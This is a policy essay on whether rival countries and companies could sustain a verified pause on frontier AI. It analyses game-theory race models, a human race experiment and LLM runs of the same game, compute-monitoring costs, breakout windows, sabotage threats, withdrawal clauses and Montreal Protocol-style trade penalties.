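When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make companies less likely to stop. A company that learns quickly of its rival's decisions can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. This problem should be smaller for a pause than for a permanent stop, because the company that stops first can resume if its rival doesn't follow.

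### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests what people do when they can see each other's moves and don't know which round is the last. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company, and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did.

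After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

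Two players who always choose safe development can each expect 59 units, which is half the prize plus 1 unit for each of nine rounds. Two who always choose unsafe development can each expect 68 units multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback, so both do better if both play unsafe until the maximum risk passes about 13 percent. An unsafe player facing a safe one expects 121.6 units multiplied by the same chance, and the safe player gets 5.4. If players could choose only between always safe and always unsafe, the maximum risk would determine which of the four games they were in.

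| Maximum risk of a setback | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Deadlock |
| 13% to 51% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 51% to 92% | Assurance game |
| Above 92% | Harmony |

By this measure, the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent was in deadlock and the other two groups were in assurance games. Real players can also mix the two choices, which makes a player who is always safe easy to exploit. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who is unsafe once and then safe beats an always-safe rival, faces only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and expects about 99 units instead of 59. Of the four strategies the researchers compared, the only stable one at 90 percent was to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

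From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90 percent. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 percent. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, didn't predict how they played.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development more than doubled if the rival had just done so. Cooperation without a treaty depends on this reciprocity, but it can also spread carelessness from one player to the other.

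The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern if anything reversed. The researchers planned these analyses after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

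The experiment also left out shared catastrophe. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied, so a careless rival never endangered anyone else. The results are therefore better evidence about retaliation than about fear of a common disaster.

### How language models behave in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

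The averages were similar, but the behaviour differed. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns, people's games fell into all of them, while almost all of the two Claude models' games fell into two. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its choices were closer than people's to the choices the payoffs favour.

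Instructions changed the models' behaviour far more than measured risk attitudes changed people's. Describing a company's head as risk-loving rather than cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, though the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

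It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues ran their full test of understanding on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the players' new positions only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent. Races between language models are therefore poor evidence of what companies or governments would do.

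### Voluntary commitments with penalties

Rivals could also make promises to each other and punish those who break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. In the model, safe development is slower and more expensive, but unsafe development can cause a disaster that wipes out all the developer's gains.

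If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the model has three zones of disaster risk. Below about 33 percent, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group. Above about 78 percent, they choose safety on their own. In between, safety would be better for the group, but the unsafe strategy tends to spread.

Before each race, two developers can commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both accept, and a developer that breaks it faces a penalty that slows it down. The other developer can impose the penalty, which slows its own progress too, or an outside institution can. A developer that refuses to commit faces no penalty, but the other is then free to be unsafe too.

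In the lower part of the middle zone, developers that commit and punish cheats become the most common type. In the upper part, most developers are safe without committing. The penalty has to hurt the cheat much more than the punisher. If it slows both equally, some developers commit, cheat and survive. In the low-risk zone, most developers decline to commit and take the risk openly. A penalty on all unsafe development would instead hold back progress that benefits the group.

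In this model, a developer that refuses to commit cannot free-ride the way a country outside a climate treaty can, because its rival races too. This holds because the commitments are between pairs. If two of three racing developers slowed down together, the third would get ahead of both.

The low-risk zone depends on the assumption that only those who take risks suffer from them. If a disaster harmed every developer, or the public, unsafe development would be worth much less to the group, and the case for letting developers opt out would be weaker. Han and colleagues also assume that each developer can slow down a rival that breaks its word. Real AI companies have no obvious lawful way to do this, though governments that control the supply of chips may have one.

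## How would cheating or withdrawal be detected and answered?

The developers in Han and colleagues' model can see when a partner breaks an agreement and can slow that partner down in response. Governments that agreed to pause frontier AI would need similar abilities. The main danger would be a breakout, in which one party resumes development secretly or suddenly. The response window is the time the others would have to detect the breakout and answer it before it becomes decisive.

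### Emissions are easier to see than AI development

Outsiders can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the coal, oil and gas it burns, because companies and customs officers keep records of fuel. Scientists can also check some claims by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012, although no country had admitted making the gas. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. The cheating went unreported for about six years, but it did little lasting harm to the ozone layer.

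Slow detection of cheating would also do little harm to the climate. If a country that emits a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide exceeded its limit by 10 percent for a year, the extra 0.4 billion tonnes would warm the planet by about 0.0002°C, and other countries would have plenty of time to respond.

AI development is hard to monitor. Satellite images can show the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, but not whether their chips are serving customers, training a more capable model or doing safety research. Researchers can also improve algorithms with far fewer chips, which would be harder to spot. A country six months behind another could take the lead with a year of undetected cheating.

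Civilian uses make cheating harder to detect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a dilemma for governments that want to curb costly competition over military technology without losing its civilian benefits. A ban on large data centres would be easy to check but would also end services that people already use. If companies may keep serving customers during a pause, inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for.

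Inspectors are also more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that inspectors who examine one new chip in every thousand have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one fake if there are 1,000, but only a 5 percent chance if there are 50. A country would need many thousands of chips to train a frontier model in secret, but it might have to tamper with only one to copy a powerful model out of a monitored system.

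### Inspections can endanger the country that admits them

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments seldom let inspectors go anywhere at any time, even though this could prove their compliance. In the paper's model, one state could arm and another monitors it. An agreement works only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack.

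These requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that spies and satellites alone would catch cheating 30 percent of the time, and that deterrence requires 60 percent. The monitoring state values the agreement at 10 and an attack at 6. Every 10 percentage points that inspections add to the detection rate also raise the value of an attack by 1, because inspectors learn where to strike. Inspections can then add up to 40 points before the monitoring state would rather attack, so an agreement is possible at any detection rate from 60 to 70 percent. If every 10 points raised the value of an attack by 2, inspections could add only 20 points, for a detection rate of 50 percent. That is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement would be possible.

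Coe and Vaynman find that the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether each side was complying. The obstacle is therefore the other military information that inspectors learn by accident.

Iraq, one of their examples, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep Germany weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count by spying.

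On this account, AI looks more like the cases that failed. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, easy to produce at many sites or similar to civilian technology, and they regard cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. They also expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state, where inspectors might learn about the economy, corruption or dissent as well as weapons. China would therefore probably give up more secrets than the United States by opening its data centres. American companies would worry instead that an inspector who learned how their best models work could help China catch up.

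Domestic politics may determine when governments accept these risks. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

### Plan A and the tools to verify it

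In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed proposal for a verified pause. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tests whether such an agreement could last.

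AI chips could be used to check some compliance. Aarne and Petrie discuss adding a small, tamper-resistant processor to each chip. It could prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit, without showing inspectors the model. Checking compliance would then expose fewer secrets.

Rival governments would first have to trust the processor, and a government might suspect a hidden flaw in a design from the other side. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor for every chip, and that the chip would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and keep a register of older chips that lack these processors.

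These tools are not yet ready for a treaty. Companies already use security hardware on chips for commercial purposes, but Aarne and Petrie expect it would often be too weak for verification between states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, hopes governments will build the means to stop one another's AI development, but assumes they won't have them. Gan leaves open whether AI inspections would work technically and asks how good they would have to be.

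### How much monitoring does a pause need?

In Gan's example, a leading country and a follower six months behind each choose to pause or race. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The table shows how these assumptions produce four payoffs.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
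|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other races | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring lowers the expected value of cheating. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If inspectors find out in time, the other country resumes development, and both get 1.0. A country that complies gets 2.5, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

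The chance of discovering a breakout in time to respond depends on the quality of the monitoring and the length of the response window. In this model, discovery happens at a random time. With a 12-month window, monitoring that would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout is enough to deter one.

Monitoring that takes an average of 18 months to discover cheating costs each country 1.5 units of payoff, and halving the time doubles the cost. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 units more than racing, neither country will pay for faster monitoring. Monitoring at this speed has a 32 percent chance of discovering cheating within 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

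A 32 percent chance of catching a breakout can be enough to deter cheating, but a country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with the best monitoring that both countries would pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 percent chance of success. Lowering that chance to 10 percent would require each government to pay 5.2 for monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

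### Why the time to respond runs out

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still, twice its six-month lag. Catching up takes longer than the lag because 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader, which slows as the follower has less left to learn. This share comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement.

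Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out in month 24 therefore has 16 times as much as it had at the start, which makes its own research four times as fast. The leader's advantage has not grown, so the follower would catch up much sooner.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months to discovery that deters cheating | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
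|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to the critical window of 6.89 months, and the agreement can't be sustained after that. The pause in the example was meant to last 36 months, and Plan A's would last 60.

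The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when the pause is so close to its end that a cheat couldn't catch up before the leader resumed anyway. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to resume after discovering a breakout, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. It also ends at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

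The countries can agree on safety research as well as a pause. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In Gan's simulations, an agreement that commits the follower to match the leader reduces the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying the same reduction to the 10 percent risk in the table of payoffs raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The extension disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

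Shorter pauses need less monitoring. A follower that cheated from the first day of a 12-month pause would catch up just as the leader resumed development. But if both countries complied and then renewed the pause, the follower could catch up by cheating for only 8.6 months, so the second pause would have to be shorter than the first.

The countries could also agree to stop adding chips. In this model, catch-up time shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a freeze on computing power would keep catch-up time constant. A freeze would be a much larger sacrifice than pausing research, since companies also need new chips to serve more customers.

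### Near-equals have less time

The more evenly matched the two countries are, the less time each has to respond if the other cheats or withdraws. A follower slows down as it approaches the leader if it relies on diffusion, but not if it relies on its own research.

| Follower's position | Response window at the start (months) | When cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
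| Six months behind, 41% of progress from diffusion | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Six months behind, same computing power as the leader, no diffusion | 4.4 | Never starts |
| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
| Level, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | Month 22.8 |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement would become possible.

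If the countries are level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan therefore assumes that a breakout between equals becomes decisive only when the lead reaches a certain length, and the result depends on that length. Roussel and colleagues found that level states can agree to pause even when a disaster would do relatively little harm, but Gan's results suggest that such a pause would be harder to police.

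Unequal stakes can also shorten the agreement. In the main example, each country gets half of the control if both race. If the leader expected to get 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. If the follower expected to get 55 percent, cooperation would last until month 25.7.

A leader can gain time by making it harder for the follower to advance. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Slowing the follower may conflict with verification. Plan A calls for transparent research, and inspectors may learn things that help their own country's developers, so measures that make cheating easier to detect could also speed it up. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

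### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says that nothing guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates are therefore not forecasts for Plan A. The example also pauses earlier than Plan A does, when AI can first automate machine-learning engineering. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, because the window shrinks in any version where computing power keeps growing and the frontier does not advance.

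Being overtaken may not be as bad as the example assumes. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the follower would overtake the leader. But the leader would still be first, at month 39.6, to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. The agreement is as fragile as Gan calculates only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to disable the leader's systems.

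Good monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to race, both will race, however good the inspectors are.

The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they raised one every five years on average, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one during Plan A's five-year pause, and each could restart the race by mistake. Aarne and Petrie point out that, in practice, evidence of cheating would range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre. They suggest that a country that had cheated could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections, although finding one secret data centre would make people wonder about others.

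### When the threat to resume is not believable

Deterrence depends on the other country resuming development when it discovers a breakout. In the main example it would, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting has a payoff of 0.6. But if a race between both countries carried a risk of more than 53 percent instead of 40, and the other numbers stayed the same, waiting would have the higher payoff. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a game of chicken, in which a country that breaks out can expect its rival to keep waiting.

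In Gan's simulations, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating, so even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter the follower. The leader's threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. Cooperation then holds until month 10.4.

If racing at full speed carries a lower chance of catastrophe, such as 25 percent, the leader's threat is believable from the start, but both countries gain less from cooperating and will pay for less monitoring. The agreement then lasts only a few days, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

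In climate treaties, as in AI agreements, the more a country gains from restraint, the less willing it is to punish cheating or withdrawal by abandoning restraint itself. Rivalry makes the threat somewhat more believable for AI.

### Keeping the head start small

An agreement can also be designed to make cheating less useful. Aarne and Petrie argue that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race.

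In Aarne and Petrie's model, the present balance of power is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if it gives the cheater at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Quick detection would keep the cheater's chance closer to 50 percent. But if winning is worth 2, a 56 percent chance is enough to make cheating worthwhile, so even a small head start could break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that valuing defeat by a rival no higher than catastrophe probably makes cheating look less tempting than it is.

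This criterion favours agreements that look weak. In one design, chips only provide evidence of what they are doing, and nothing physically prevents a country from leaving. In another, chips block forbidden computations, and the rules can change only if all the main parties sign the change. A country that found a way around the block could race while its rivals' chips were still locked, whereas under the first design the rivals could resume as soon as they detected the breakout. Gan's example shows how much delay could matter, since two months of it shorten the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9.

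Locked chips would be better if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but Aarne and Petrie consider that implausible at present. They also warn that if the more open design collapsed, every country would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for use, and the race that followed could be very fast.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A country could also respond to a breakout by stopping the rival's project instead of restarting its own. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers already have some ability to do this through cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, strikes on data centres. They expect the threat to deter any state from trying to dominate the others with AI, and call the resulting balance mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

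Sabotage has two advantages over resuming development. It doesn't add a second dangerous project to the first, so a country might still be willing to use it when the risk of racing is very high. It can also hurt the cheat more. Suppose sabotage leaves a cheat with a payoff of 0 in Gan's example instead of 1.0. The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would then fall from 32 to 22 percent, and cooperation would last until about month 30.

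The threat of sabotage is less convincing than this arithmetic makes it seem. A saboteur has to discover the project first, so sabotage can supplement monitoring but can't replace it. Sabotage may only delay a project whose developers have copies of the model and can move to other sites. Nobody has agreed on how much progress would justify an attack, so a government might attack too early or too late. A nuclear-armed victim might retaliate. The threat also gives each country a reason to hide and protect its data centres, which would make verification harder.

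A treaty could let countries stop a breakout without attacking anything. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that need regular licences to keep working, with each bloc able to withhold licences for the other's chips. They compare this to the balance that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, though with less risk of escalation. But a country could also threaten to switch off chips that run hospitals or banks to win an unrelated dispute, and a country that had secretly removed the licence requirement from its own chips could disable everyone else's. Governments may therefore be unwilling to give rivals this power.

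### Leaving openly

A country can leave an agreement without cheating. Open withdrawal gives it little or no head start, because the others can resume development at the same time. In Gan's example, it would end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5. Withdrawal clauses are therefore less dangerous than secret breakouts, and they may persuade governments to sign.

Finke proposes terms for a five-year agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used to train AI. A party could withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond before the outsider's data centre was ready. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

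Governments have used the withdrawal clauses in earlier treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed to defend itself against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members do not recognise the withdrawal as valid. The United States has used the Paris Agreement's clause twice. Governments can also stop cooperating without leaving. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, after accusing the United States of violating it.

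Governments would also have to decide when an AI agreement had achieved its purpose. Finke examined eight earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending on those grounds. An AI agreement needs such conditions because delay has drawbacks, but they are hard to write. A panel of experts might judge AI safe enough before some governments did, or long after. The accident record would be weak evidence, because the most dangerous systems would not exist yet and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident deliberately.

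Finke therefore suggests that a new organisation spend the five years working out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. The model is the ozone regime, in which the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. For AI, the limits would have to come first because the technology is moving fast.

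A fixed end date would also give companies that expected the cap to lapse a reason to stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for that day. In Harstad's model, by contrast, countries that expect a short climate treaty invest too little in clean technology.

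## Can the trade penalties and payments used in environmental treaties work for AI?

Governments that discover a breakout can resume development too, but doing so also endangers them. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this kind of response an internal penalty, because the punishers respond to a violation by doing the same thing. An external penalty targets another part of the relationship, usually trade. Nordhaus cites Barrett's finding that very few treaties on global public goods get countries to do much more than they would alone, and that those that succeed include external penalties.

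Some treaties apply trade penalties to countries that never join. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note on the proposed plastics treaty, cites the treaties on endangered species, hazardous waste and the ozone layer as examples. The ozone treaty has been the most successful of these.

### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined, even though the ozone layer is a public good and each country could have left the effort to others.

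One reason is that members restricted trade with non-members. *Article 4*, the trade rules published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also had to list products containing CFCs, ban imports of those products from non-members, and discourage exports of CFC-making technology to them. A non-member that met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it could be exempt.

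*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This requirement protected the first countries to join from the risk of giving up CFCs almost alone.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its richer members agreed to pay the additional costs that poorer ones would face, through a shared fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund spent roughly $4 billion in its first three decades.

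Substitutes also lowered the cost of complying with the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell the replacement chemicals. US government analysts estimated that the treaty's benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed its cost to the United States even if no other country acted. In the linear model, b was greater than c for the United States, the largest consumer, so it had no reason to free-ride. The trade limits and payments only had to bring in countries with less to gain.

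This makes it hard to say how much the trade limits achieved. Some negotiators later described them as a way to attract members, while others thought the main purpose was to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

### How a trade penalty changes the linear model

In the linear model with ten countries, b = 1 and c = 3.5, only four countries sign. A country that abates gives up 2.5 more than it gets back from its own effort. Now suppose, again as an illustration, that each country also gains 1 from trading with each of the others, and that treaty members trade only with each other.

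| Other countries already in the treaty | Trading partners if a country joins | Trading partners if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −5.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 6.5 |

Once six countries have joined, a seventh gains by joining too, and the rest follow. All ten then abate, each gains 6.5 compared with having no treaty, and none loses any trade. A country that left would save 2.5 and lose 9.

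A treaty with no members is also stable, because no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the others. A minimum number of ratifications solves this problem. If the rules apply only once seven countries have ratified, a country can ratify early without being cut off while it waits for others to join.

Trade restrictions are also a more believable threat than ending abatement. If one of the ten leaves, each of the other nine would lose 1 by refusing to trade with it, but 5.5 by polluting again. The country that left would lose far more from the restrictions than any other country.

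Payments can bring in a country that finds abatement unusually expensive. Suppose abating costs the tenth country 9.5, leaving it with a net loss of 8.5. Its abatement is worth 9 to the other nine together, so they could pay it 8.5 and still gain 0.5. If staying out would cost the tenth country 5 in lost trade, they would have to pay only 3.5.

### Tariffs on countries that stay out

Members of Nordhaus's proposed climate club would set a minimum price on carbon and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join at four carbon prices and at tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

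| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Effect of tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% is enough for all of the possible gain |
| $25 | 18% | 3% is enough for all of the possible gain |
| $50 | 36% | 5% is enough for nearly all of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% doesn't bring in every region |

Small tariffs have such a large effect partly because members profit from imposing them. At a carbon price of $25, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside a club of rich countries that charged no tariff. If the club charged 4 percent, the United States would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. As an outsider, it would lose $15.6 billion from the tariffs on its exports. As a member, it would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside, because a small tariff pushes down the price of imports.

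A club can fail by demanding too much of its members. At moderate tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50. At the higher price, most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join, and a club with few members could impose only a small penalty on those outside.

The simulations assume that no country retaliates. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but large economies would first have to agree. Even without retaliation, China joined in 63 percent of the simulations with a tariff and India in 53 percent, compared with 83 percent for the European Union.

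No group of countries has formed such a club. The closest measure is the European Union's carbon border levy, which entered its full phase in January 2026. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity now owe a charge for the emissions released in making them, and are due to start buying certificates to cover it in February 2027. They can deduct any carbon price paid abroad, which gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the money.

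Nordhaus found that carbon border charges do little to attract members, because they apply only to the carbon in traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity. The European levy was designed mainly to prevent carbon leakage. Turkey passed a law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, though the levy was not its only reason. Russia challenged the levy at the World Trade Organization the same year. It is too early to judge whether the levy will change other countries' climate policies.

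### What an AI club could withhold

Members of an AI agreement can refuse to sell outsiders AI chips, the machines that make them or access to the best models, whereas members of a climate treaty cannot deny outsiders the benefit of a stable climate. If the main supplier countries joined, they would control most of this supply. Withholding chips would penalise outsiders and could also prevent them from building frontier systems, which is hard to do without chips.

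Scher and colleagues designed their November 2025 agreement partly on this principle. The United States and China would lead it and would be the first members of its Executive Council. Access to AI infrastructure would be the reward for joining. In a post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI, the institute where they work, also proposes technical help for poorer members and a larger share of the monitoring costs for richer ones. Penalties would become more severe in stages:

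- A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the dispute continued, the Council could send inspectors, and the host would have to admit them within 24 hours.
- If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions.
- Outsiders would be unable to buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Trade sanctions, restrictions on assets and visa bans could follow.
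- As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project to build superintelligence, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

These penalties are much stronger against small countries than against the two leaders. The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so while the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and, if necessary, on an attack. Economic penalties can also fail against a determined small country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

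The agreement would also penalize leaving. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. A country that leaves a climate treaty regains its earlier freedom, but one that left this agreement would be worse off than if it had never joined. That would discourage members from leaving but could also deter governments from signing.

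MIRI expects countries outside the agreement to cause problems even if they never come close to superintelligence. Researchers might move there, members might secretly fund laboratories there, and companies there could undercut competitors that have to pay for safety measures. The agreement would therefore bar members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere. Former AI researchers would be offered paid work on safer projects, as Soviet weapons scientists were by an international centre set up in 1994.

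An AI club could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for technology that reduces emissions. Members could keep sharing safety methods with outsiders while denying them chips, although some safety methods also make systems more capable. Other penalties would be difficult to apply. The protocol's members considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided this wasn't feasible. Customs officers would likewise struggle to tell whether a foreign company had designed its products with a banned AI system.

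### Chip controls against a leading power

Trade penalties work best against countries that depend heavily on the countries imposing them, and China is less dependent than most. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Unlike the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol, these controls gave Chinese companies no way to regain access by limiting their AI development. They are therefore better evidence of how much such a penalty hurts than of whether it could persuade a country to join an agreement.

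The export controls on advanced chips seem to have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban rather than money. But Chinese developers released models only months behind the best American ones. Some of them rented chips abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers also took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

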